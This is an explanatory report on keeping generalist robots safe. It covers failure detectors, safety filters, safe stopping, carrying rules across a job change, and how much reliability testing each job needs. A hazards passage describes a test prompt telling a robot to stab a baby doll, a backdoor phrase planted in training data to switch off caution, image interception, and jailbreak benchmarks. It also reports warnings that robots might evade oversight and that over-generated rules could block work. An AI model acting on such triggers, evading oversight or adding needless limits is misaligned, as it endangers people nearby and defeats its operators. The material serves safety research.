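| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Requests for help | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| Task completed if the robot never asks | 38% | 51% |

Asking for help made a large difference, but the robots asked often. The sorting robot needed help at least once in 92 percent of its 50 trials. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The method limits errors in choosing a plan, but not errors in carrying it out. It also assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the helper chooses the right option.

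The exact guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1-\epsilon$$

where $x$ is a new request with its list of options, $y$ is the correct option and $C(x)$ is the set of options the robot keeps. The probability is an average over cases drawn like the calibration examples, and an average can hide serious failures. If one ward request in ten came from a patient who must not drink, the robot could be wrong about every one of them and still meet a 90 percent target.

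The robot's error rate when it acts alone can also be higher than its overall error rate. If it acts alone on 40 percent of requests and makes all its errors there, a 10 percent overall error rate means it gets a quarter of those requests wrong.

The average also covers the choice of calibration examples, so a particular set may give a worse result. With 199 examples and a 10 percent error target, fewer than 2 in 100 calibration sets would lead the robot to keep the correct option less than 85 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99 percent of calibration sets would meet the target.

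### Detecting failure during a movement

A robot may send 50 motor commands a second, so it cannot ask a multiple-choice question about each one. Researchers have since applied conformal prediction to movement by attaching a *failure detector* to the VLA. The detector is usually a small network that calculates a warning score several times a second and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using successful attempts, so that few of those attempts would trigger the alarm.

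One possible warning sign is unfamiliarity, measured by how far the VLA's internal numbers are from those it produced during training. However, *SAFE* argues that a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. π0.7 succeeded at 60 to 80 percent of new tasks, so a detector that flagged every new task would usually be wrong. Another sign is a large disagreement between successive action chunks where they overlap, which suggests that the robot is losing control of the task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the two signs in a detector that needs no recordings of failures.

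The detector in *SAFE* learns from both successful and failed attempts. It reads the VLA's internal numbers, which were similar during failures at different tasks. On new tasks in simulation, its better version scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. In the examples shown from a real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm at that point can prevent further mistakes, but it can't keep the robot from dropping a glass.

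Part of the timing problem comes from the training labels. If an attempt fails, *SAFE* labels every moment of it as failure, including the start, when the robot was still working normally. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this makes alarms come too early or too late. They train their detector first on signs of failure such as frozen or erratic movement, then have people mark the moment of failure in the recordings the detector is least certain about.

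Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train their detector only on what happens up to the failure, because the aftermath, such as a cup lying on the floor, can teach it little about warning signs. They tested the detector on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in 14 simulated runs, using ten different divisions of the tasks into known and new. They counted an alarm as timely if it came at or before the moment of failure.

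| False-alarm target | False alarms, known tasks | Timely alarms, known tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Timely alarms, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 83.1% | 56.9% | 77.3% |

The false-alarm columns show the share of successful attempts that triggered an alarm, and the other columns show the share of failures that the detector caught in time. Even on known tasks, a detector tuned to raise few false alarms missed nearly half the failures.

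The detector did worse on a real robot arm. It gave timely alarms for 48 percent of failures on known tasks and 26 percent on new ones, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40 percent. The *SAFE* detector reached 25 percent on the new tasks, and it outperformed the newer detector when Podolinsky and colleagues placed the moment of failure one second later.

These figures don't give the warning time in seconds. An alarm that sounds at the instant of failure counts as timely, although nobody could act on it. A buyer would need to know how many alarms leave enough time for a particular response, such as half a second for the robot to stop or a minute for an operator to take over.

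The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. In these simulations, 58 percent of attempts failed, so most alarms were correct. Suppose a robot failed only 2 percent of the time, as the bearing-factory robots did at worst. If the detector still raised false alarms on 9.3 percent of successful attempts and caught 53.4 percent of failures in time, 1,000 attempts would produce about 91 false alarms and 11 correct ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

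### Why a new job breaks the guarantee

The argument about the 200 places works only if the new case and the calibration examples come from the same source. When the warehouse robot moves to a hospital, its examples still come from the warehouse. A patient due for surgery asks for water, and the model gives 0.97 to fetching it and 0.01 to checking with a nurse. Only fetching the water passes the threshold, so the robot goes ahead without asking. The 90 percent guarantee no longer applies, and the robot's output doesn't show this.

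The results above show the same effect in failure detectors. A threshold meant to allow 20 percent false alarms allowed 37 percent on new tasks. The detector also missed more failures, and timely alarms fell from 73 to 62 percent. Changing the threshold could improve one of these figures only by worsening the other.

The most direct repair is to collect new calibration examples in the new job. This is quick for the planner, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 examples of single-step requests in about an hour and a half. A failure detector needs complete attempts by the robot. With $n$ successful attempts, the lowest false-alarm target that the simplest conformal method allows is $1/(n+1)$. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for each calibration on their real arm, so they could not go below about 7 percent. A 1 percent target would take at least 99 successes in the new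 job. Computing time is a minor obstacle, because their detector trains in about seven seconds.

Engineers can also prepare a detector for change by training and calibrating it with altered versions of familiar scenes, as *SAFECAST* (2026) does. This can help only with the kinds of change the engineers thought of, and hospitals and warehouses differ in more than lighting and furniture.

Podolinsky and colleagues tried a different fix, called Learn-then-Test. It looks for a threshold that meets both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of timely alarms, and returns none if the calibration data do not support both. With false alarms limited to 20 percent and timely alarms required to reach at least 35 percent, it returned a threshold in 7 of the 14 runs. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 5 of those 7 runs, compared with 3 of 14 for the ordinary threshold.

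Much of that improvement seems to come from caution rather than better detection. In the 7 runs, the detector averaged 15.5 percent false alarms and 37 percent timely alarms on new tasks. The ordinary threshold with a 10 percent target performed almost the same, at 15.6 and 35.3 percent. Refusing to set a threshold is still useful, because the buyer then knows that the detector is inadequate. But the procedure decides using examples from known tasks, so it can approve a detector that fails in the new job.

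### Handing the work to a person

A correct alarm helps only if someone can respond in time. A cup that slips from a robot's hand a metre above the floor lands in less than half a second, long before a remote operator could look at the right screen. Tsai and colleagues describe robots that detect a danger only after no safe response remains. Handing control to an operator therefore suits problems that develop slowly, or that the robot can hold in a safe state while it waits. The operator also needs time to see what the robot was doing, what it is holding and what has gone wrong.

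Attention is harder to maintain when the robot usually succeeds. An operator who has watched 200 good attempts has little reason to study the next one closely, and one who finds that nine in ten alarms are false may start dismissing them unread. Questions can fail in the same way if the helper routinely accepts the first option. A supplier could measure attention by occasionally inserting a test alarm with a known answer.

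The helper must also know the answer. Suppose the robot keeps the correct option 90 percent of the time and asks for help with 67 percent of requests, as in the kitchen. If the helper gets one answer in ten wrong, the share of correct choices could fall to about 83 percent. A warehouse operator can tell the robot which box a customer ordered, but might well approve the glass of water for the patient. That question should go to a nurse, and a question about an unusual artery should go to a surgeon.

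To choose a helper automatically, the software would have to recognise the kind of problem. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector predicts the type of failure, such as a poor grasp or the wrong object. On new tasks in simulation, its top prediction was right 20 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. Its top three predictions included the right type 56 to 60 percent of the time. For now, a hospital would do better to have one person on the ward receive every alarm and decide whom to call.

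### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 40 robots, each of which attempts 10 tasks an hour. Every alarm takes a remote operator three minutes, including the time to understand the scene. In the familiar job, 5 percent of attempts would fail without help. The company then reassigns all the robots to a new job, in which 30 percent would fail. Applying the simulated detector's rates at the 10 percent target gives these hourly figures:

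| | Familiar job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without help | 20 | 120 |
| Failures with a timely alarm | 11 | 42 |
| Failures without a timely alarm | 9 | 78 |
| False alarms | 35 | 44 |
| Alarms to answer | 46 | 86 |
| Operators' work | 2.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Average wait with 3 operators | 2.5 minutes | Grows without limit |
| Average wait with 5 operators | 7 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
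| Average wait with 7 operators | Under 1 second | 12 seconds |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula that assumes alarms arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. Waits rise steeply as operators get close to being busy all the time, because several robots sometimes need help at once. A fault that affected every robot, such as a bad software update, would cause much longer waits.

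Three operators can cope with the familiar job if a robot can safely wait two or three minutes. The new job needs five operators for a similar wait. Extra operators would not help with the 78 failures an hour that come without a timely alarm. If the company chose the 20 percent threshold instead, these failures would fall to about 46 an hour, but the operators would have 178 alarms an hour to answer. Answering them would take almost nine hours of work every hour, or one fully occupied operator for every four or five robots.

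## Preventing harm while the robot works and when it changes jobs

A remote operator cannot react fast enough to prevent some accidents, such as a dropped cup, so a robot also needs protections that act without waiting for a person. Factories have long used fences, speed limits and force limits. These work because engineers know what the robot will handle and who will be near it, but they may know neither after the robot changes jobs.

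### Hazards that grow with versatility

Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

A contextual hazard depends on the situation as well as the robot's movement. For example, a robot can safely leave a blanket on a chair but not on a space heater. The number of such combinations grows faster than the robot's list of skills. A robot with 10 tasks and 10 kinds of object has up to 100 pairings to handle safely, and doubling both raises the limit to 400. Different rooms and people add more combinations.

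Misalignment covers behaviour that people would object to even though the user meant no harm. Someone who tells a robot to "clean the kitchen" assumes it won't mix bleach with ammonia or sweep the rubbish under a rug. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots could eventually gather resources or evade human oversight because doing so would help with almost any task. The experiments they cite on deception and collusion used AI models without bodies, so this risk is more speculative for robots than the risk of mixing dangerous chemicals.

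Adversarial actors misuse a robot or attack its software. A welding arm can't follow a spoken order to stab someone, but a robot that takes any instruction might try. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes a Robocurve test in which testers placed a doll representing a baby next to a baguette and told the robot to stab the object that was not the bread. Across Robocurve's tests, robots crossed the accepted risk threshold 27 percent of the time. The figure rose to 88 percent when the testers deliberately blurred the camera images, which suggests that a dirty lens could be dangerous even without an attacker.

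Attackers can also tamper with a robot's training data or camera images instead of giving it an order. Sinha and colleagues describe how someone could plant a phrase such as "for testing only" in a model's training data, so that the phrase later switches off the model's cautious behaviour. Many robots send their camera images to a model in a data centre, and an attacker who intercepted the images could edit out a warning sign.

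### Semantic safety and the ASIMOV tests

Engineers can define a collision precisely, as a set of positions and speeds that the robot must avoid. They have no such definition for semantic safety, because the danger depends on what the objects are. The harm may also come later than it does in a collision. If a robot hands a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, nothing looks wrong until the child chokes on it.

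Google DeepMind has developed a series of tests, named after Asimov, to measure how well AI models recognise such dangers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- The injury part describes a situation in words. The model predicts what kind of injury could result, or whether a given action would make injury more or less likely.
- The video part has 287 scenarios and asks whether the person shown faces a realistic risk of injury.
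- The constraints part has 164 pairs of an image and a safety rule for a particular robot, such as a limit on the force it can use. The model answers by marking points in the image, and it breaks the rule if any point lands on an object that the rule excludes.

The constraints part is the most relevant to a robot that changes jobs, because the rules depend on the robot's body. *ARC* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the rules at least 30 percent of the time. Models also scored higher on understanding danger in text than in video. Small models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in data centres, which is a problem because a robot near people needs answers quickly.

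Those models date from 2025, and Google has since released newer ones for robots. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of human proximity. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with that release in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports when a task is impossible and asks a person for help.

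In November 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round its refusals. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them. This is the company's own figure, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made about 140 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

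A model that recognises a hazard may still fail to make the robot avoid it. In the paired scenes that Chen and colleagues built, VLAs often went as far towards the dangerous action as towards the safe one. In a task involving an electrical outlet, they committed to the safe version in 78 percent of attempts and to the dangerous version in 80 percent. Engineers who rely on refusal therefore have to check that the robot never started the dangerous task, not just that it didn't finish.

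### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* checks each movement that the controller proposes, and changes or blocks it if it would break a safety limit. A common kind uses a *control barrier function*, which is a number $h$ that measures how much safety margin remains. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, the margin is

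$$h = d - 0.5$$

The robot is within its limit as long as $h$ is not negative. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h$$

The left side is the margin's rate of change, which is negative when the robot approaches. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

If the person is 1.5 m away, the margin $h$ is 1 m. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 1 m/s, which is therefore the robot's maximum approach speed. At a distance of 1 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s. A robot that started at 1.5 m and always approached at the limit would be 0.55 m away after three seconds and would never reach 0.5 m. When the controller commands too much speed, the filter substitutes the permitted movement closest to the one commanded.

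A person's movement towards the robot counts towards the rate at which the margin may shrink. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to stand still when they are 1.5 m apart. At 1.2 m, the margin may shrink by only 0.7 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, no movement satisfies the condition.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter does not depend on how the controller works. This helps when a robot changes jobs, because the supplier can replace the controller and keep the filter. But the limits it enforces may have to change, since a robot that must stay half a metre from everyone could move boxes in a warehouse but could not hand a patient a cup.

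The formula also protects only against dangers that $h$ measures. A robot moving the lamp that Tsai and colleagues describe could keep its arm 30 cm from the glass pitcher, a comfortable margin against collision, while the lamp's cord caught on the pitcher and pulled it off the table.

An engineer who knew about the cord could add another margin. If 60 cm of cord lay between the lamp and the pitcher's handle, $h$ could be 60 cm minus the distance from the lamp to the handle, and the filter would slow the lamp as the cord straightened. But the cord has to be detected first, which is harder than the mathematics.

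### Turning worded rules into limits on movement

A language model can supply some of the missing rules. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, combined GPT-4o with a safety filter on a robot arm:

1. The software builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects in it.
2. It asks GPT-4o about the object in the robot's hand and each object nearby. For a cup of water and a laptop, it asks whether "above" is a dangerous position, and does the same for other relationships such as "under" and "around". It asks several times and takes the majority answer.
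3. It turns each dangerous relationship into a shape. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the robot's reach and forbids the hand to enter that space.
4. GPT-4o also decides whether the robot should approach an object more slowly and whether it should avoid rotating what it holds. The filter then adjusts the arm's movements 45 times a second.

The software considers 12 relationships for each object on the table, so a table with 17 objects requires about 200 questions for each item the robot picks up.

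People then teleoperated the arm through 40 movements with each type of filter. The table shows the average share of time that the arm was breaking at least one rule, for four of the eight combinations.

| Object held | Objects nearby | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
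| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The sponge needed only protection from collisions, while the other objects needed rules about what they could do. The zeros show that the arm obeyed its rules, but they don't show whether the rules were right. In a separate test with more than 50 known rules, the language model found 99 percent of them, but 40 percent of the rules it proposed were unnecessary. Too many unnecessary rules could stop a robot from doing its job.

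The scenes were also static. The filter barred the arm from the forbidden spaces but only discouraged it from tilting a cup, because a strict limit on tilting could have left the arm with no permitted movement. The absence of violations therefore does not guarantee that the cup stayed level.

Ravichandran and colleagues developed a similar method, CORE, for mobile robots. A vision-language model looks at each camera image and writes rules such as "around the wet-floor sign" or "between the cones". Other software finds those objects in the image and marks the safe and unsafe areas on a map of 20 cm squares, so a line of cones becomes a barrier even though the robot could easily fit between them. The margin $h$ is the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area.

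They tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 trials, the controller tried to take the robot somewhere it shouldn't go:

| Method | Unsafe trips prevented | Safe trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision filter | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Rules that a language model wrote in advance | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. It failed mainly because it put a limit in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The filter enforced every limit it received, so better control software would not have prevented these failures.

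The vision-language model took about four seconds to judge an image, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 4 m. In two of the simulated failures, the model recognised the danger too late. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90 percent of trips should be safe, assuming that the area within 4 m of the robot is clear and that the model performs as it did on their test images. The first assumption would fail if, for example, a child ran out from behind a bed.

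Robots need a fast filter to protect nearby people and a slower model to apply rules that depend on meaning. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three safeguards each missed 10 percent of hazards independently, together they would miss 0.1 percent. But if all three relied on one camera and its lens was dirty, they could all miss the same hazard. Tsai and colleagues similarly warn that a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed while relying on the same outdated picture of the room.

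### When stopping is dangerous

The CORE filter's model of the robot assumes that it can stand still at any moment, so the filter always has a safe option in that model. Many industrial arms come close to this. An emergency stop cuts the power to the motors, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is.

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it collapses if someone cuts the power. If its joints lock in mid-stride, it topples. To stop safely, it has to keep its motors running long enough to put its foot down and regain its balance, or to lower itself to the floor. An emergency stop should therefore start one of these movements and cut the power only at the end.

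A load can make stopping dangerous even for a fixed arm. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents a method for finding the fastest stop that will not spill an open container. Tsai and colleagues describe a test of it in which an arm carried water. An ordinary emergency stop took 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees.

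If the arm started at 1 m/s and slowed evenly, the gentler stop would need about 7 cm more room. A robot carrying a hot drink therefore has to react earlier than one carrying an empty cup. If it detects the person too late, it cannot avoid both a collision and a spill. Tsai and colleagues say it should avoid the person first and then limit the spill.

Refusing a task can cause problems because the robot may already be moving or holding something. According to The Next Web, Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts when someone comes close and resumes only when the area is clear. This is sensible for a robot that is moving crates, but on a hospital ward the patient is always close, so the robot could stop with the patient half out of bed and not resume.

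### The energy of a fall

A robot that falls releases energy equal to its mass times the strength of gravity times the drop of its centre of mass. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m, this is

$$E = 70 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 550 \text{ joules}$$

A 5 kg bag dropped from about 11 m would land with the same energy. A person under the robot would usually absorb only part of it, because the floor would take some.

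Padding helps, but a supplier should not rely on it to make a fall onto a patient harmless. If it absorbed all 550 joules while being squashed by 5 cm, the average force would still be about 11,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car, although spreading that force over a larger area would reduce the pressure.

Engineers can reduce the danger in several other ways:

- A robot that crouches before it topples has less far to fall. If its centre of mass has only 0.4 m left to drop, the energy is halved to about 275 joules.
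- A reserve battery can power the crouch when the main battery fails.
- The controller can make falls less likely. SiliconANGLE reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's whole body and can adjust its centre of gravity to reduce the risk.
- A monitor can estimate whether the robot is still able to stop safely, and start a stop before that ability is lost. Tsai and colleagues cite work on learned monitors of this kind for humanoids.
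- Wheels and a wide, heavy base remove most of the problem on a level floor.

People can also stay out of range, but the distance has to allow for the robot falling over. The half-metre limit in the earlier example would stop a robot from walking into someone, yet a robot 1.7 m tall could still topple onto a person standing 1.5 m away.

### What the old job leaves behind

Cancelling a robot's task does not put down the tray in its hands, turn off the tap or clean its gripper. Tsai and colleagues argue that a safety rule should stay in force until the physical danger has gone, even if the robot has started other tasks since.

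In one example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint remains. It might even have recorded the cloth as "cleaned" because it had sent the command to start rinsing. But starting to rinse a cloth, or even finishing, doesn't guarantee that the cloth is clean, and it is safe to use only if it is.

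Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot keep a record for each such rule, listing the object, the evidence for its present condition and the evidence that would end the rule. The record has to stay linked to the same object, because another cloth that looks identical may be clean. It also has to be separate from the memory the robot uses for its work, which may discard a fact once the current task no longer needs it.

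Existing methods cover parts of this problem. Tsai and colleagues describe SafeManip, a benchmark with a rule that a contaminated tool must not touch a clean surface until the robot has sanitised the tool. But SafeManip gets the tool's exact condition from a simulator, whereas a real robot would have to find it out. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing real robots with washable paint and white fabric. The scene would look the same in every trial, but the robot would have verified the cleaning in some trials, left it unfinished in others, and only recorded it as complete in the rest. The paint on the fabric would show whether the robot had remembered correctly.

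The robot also needs to know who may lift a rule. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who forbids a robot to enter a room. A guest may ask the robot to fetch things from elsewhere but can't lift the ban. On a hospital ward, a patient may ask for water, but only a nurse or doctor should be able to end that patient's fast. A VLA can't reliably tell who has this authority, because it receives both the rule and the request as text. Tsai and colleagues therefore want a separate check, outside the model, on who may change the rules.

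### A worked changeover

Suppose the ward robot is cleaning up a spill when a nurse tells it to help serve lunch. It is holding a dirty cloth, a bucket is filling under a tap, and the floor is wet. The patient in bed 2 must not eat or drink before an operation. The following rules should survive the change of job:

| Situation | Rule that stays in force | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty cloth in the gripper | Keep it away from clean surfaces | The robot puts it in the laundry bin and sees it there |
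| Contaminated gripper | Do not touch food, cups or patients | Staff fit a clean gripper, or check that disinfection has worked |
| Bucket under a running tap | Do not leave it unattended | The robot turns off the tap and sees that the water has stopped |
| Wet floor | Leave the warning sign up | A new inspection shows that the floor is dry |
| Patient fasting in bed 2 | Give no food or drink | An authorised nurse or doctor ends the fast |

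The existing research does not supply a complete procedure for this, but its findings suggest one:

1. The robot acknowledges the request but does not start the new job. The cleaning rules and its control of balance and grip stay active.
2. It deals with whatever will get worse soonest. Here it turns off the tap, then puts the cloth in the bin. If it can't turn off the tap, it calls someone and stays there.
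3. It lists the remaining rules and hands over any unfinished work. A named member of staff takes responsibility for the wet floor, and the warning sign stays up.
4. The robot moves to a parking place where it cannot fall. Staff replace or disinfect the gripper.
5. The supplier's software loads the model and settings for serving lunch. It checks that they match the new gripper's weight, shape and force limits, and that any failure detector has a threshold set for this job.
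6. The lunch rules take effect before any cleaning rule ends. If the rules conflict, for example because one requires half a metre of space around patients and another lets the robot hand over a tray, the robot waits for an authorised person to decide.
7. A nurse watches it carry an empty tray, then a full cup of cold water. Someone triggers a stop during each trial to check that the robot keeps its balance and does not spill.
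8. The robot starts serving. The fasting rule remains, as does any other rule whose ending condition it has not verified.

These steps would take far too long if a robot switched between cleaning and serving ten times a day. A hospital could avoid much of the work by keeping separate robots for dirty and clean jobs, or by using grippers that staff can change in seconds. It could also run the full trial in step 7 once for each combination of software and gripper, then do only a short check at later changeovers. It can't skip the first two steps, because the water keeps running regardless of the schedule.

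Moving a robot from a warehouse to a hospital requires the same steps on a larger scale. The warehouse has to take over any half-finished work, and the hospital has to clean the whole robot rather than just its gripper. The record of unresolved rules should travel with the robot and include any damage or contamination that warehouse staff did not fix. If the robot loses power or restarts partway through, it should treat every unverified item as unresolved, even if its last task record is marked "complete".

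## How much testing each new job needs

In the changeover above, a nurse watches the robot carry an empty tray and then a full cup. This trial could expose an obvious fault, such as settings for the wrong gripper. It provides almost no evidence about rarer faults, because even a robot that drops half of what it carries would pass one time in four.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent. Its chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate, $p_U$, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

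$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a robot passes every test, the number of tests sets an upper limit on its plausible failure rate. A robot that fails more often than this would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the limit as 13.9 percent after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50. For the surgical robot that clipped and cut correctly on all eight test gallbladders, the limit is 31 percent.

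The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to support a claim. The last column assumes one robot making six deliveries an hour without a break.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 57 years |

Allowing one failure raises the required number of runs from 2,995 to about 4,740. The supplier has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it plans 2,995 runs and extends the test to 4,740 only because a failure occurred, a robot with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 runs has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. A robot with a failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs and therefore failing a test that allows no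 failures.

Independence between trials is the hardest assumption to satisfy. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Suppose one ward in 30 has glass doors that the robot cannot see. A supplier that made all 2,995 deliveries on one randomly chosen ward would have a 29 in 30 chance of missing the fault. To be 95 percent sure of including a ward with glass doors, it would have to test on 89 randomly chosen wards.

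Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. A hospital with 200 robot deliveries a day would average one failure every five days, which is tolerable if a failure means a box of gloves arrives late, but not if it means the robot knocks someone over. At a rate of 1 in a million, the hospital would average one failure about every 14 years.

### Failures too rare to test for

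*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such tests would take for systems like aircraft controls. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

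Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each correction also produces a new program, so the failure-free runs before it are evidence about the old program rather than the one now in use.

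Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is hard.

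A hospital therefore needs evidence about serious injuries that does not depend on how often the software makes a mistake. If a robot is light and slow, and its motors are too weak to crush a hand, engineers can calculate the worst harm it could do in a collision.

### Twenty jobs

Suppose a supplier wants to claim that its robot has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 jobs. If the true rate is just above that limit in every job, the robot has almost a 5 percent chance of passing each job's test by luck, so it will pass at least one about 64 percent of the time.

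A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the 20 claims. Each claim then gets 0.25 percent:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 5{,}989$$

The supplier needs 5,989 runs without a failure in each job, or about 120,000 in all. At ten minutes per run, that is 20,000 robot-hours. Even a robot that failed once in 10,000 runs would fail about 12 times, so the supplier would have to allow some failures and plan for more runs.

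Pooling the results would take fewer runs than testing each job separately, but it could hide a high failure rate in one job. The supplier could complete 2,995 runs in total without a failure, about 150 in each job, and claim that the average failure rate across the jobs is below 1 in 1,000. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which pools robot results in this way, notes that doing so treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable, which they may not be. A robot that fails on average once in 100 runs at one of the jobs would still have a 22 percent chance of completing its 150 runs there without a failure.

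A better way to share evidence is to test the work that all the jobs have in common separately. Suppose every job consists of a ten-minute drive and a final step, such as filling a drawer, that takes ten seconds. The supplier splits the allowed failures equally between the two parts, so each has to fail less than once in 2,000 attempts. The supplier now has 21 claims to test, one for driving and 20 for the final steps, and each needs about 12,100 clean trials. That is more trials than before, but most last only ten seconds, so the total falls from 20,000 robot-hours to about 2,700.

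This saving is valid only if driving is the same in every job. The wheels, sensors and driving software must be identical, and the tests must cover the heaviest load, the highest speed and the worst floor in any of the 20 jobs. The robot's arrival must also not interfere with the final step, for example by leaving it too far from the drawer. Engineers can check this by testing a sample of complete jobs. If these fail more often than the separate results predict, driving and the final step affect each other, and the supplier cannot simply add their failure rates.

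### Simulation and world models

Simulation can provide many more test runs than a real robot and can include dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. In a conventional simulator, engineers model the objects and the physics. A *world model* is instead a neural network trained to predict what will happen next, for example by generating video of what a robot's cameras would show after a given movement.

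Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 for this purpose in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The simulation begins with a picture of a scene. A VLA proposes a movement, Veo generates what four cameras would then show, and the VLA responds to those views. The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 runs on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of the VLA and five tasks.

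In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions in much the same order as the real tests did, but its predicted success rates were too low. A supplier could use it to choose between versions, but not to tell a hospital how often a robot will fail.

The simulator also predicted which changes would cause the most trouble. For the best version of the VLA, an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table. Real-world tests produced the same ranking. The generated videos also showed a cause. The robot often reached for a familiar object instead of the one named in the instruction, such as a banana when it was told to put a brush in a bowl.

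Choromanski and colleagues then searched for dangerous behaviour by adding hazards to the pictures. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. Both failures recurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props.

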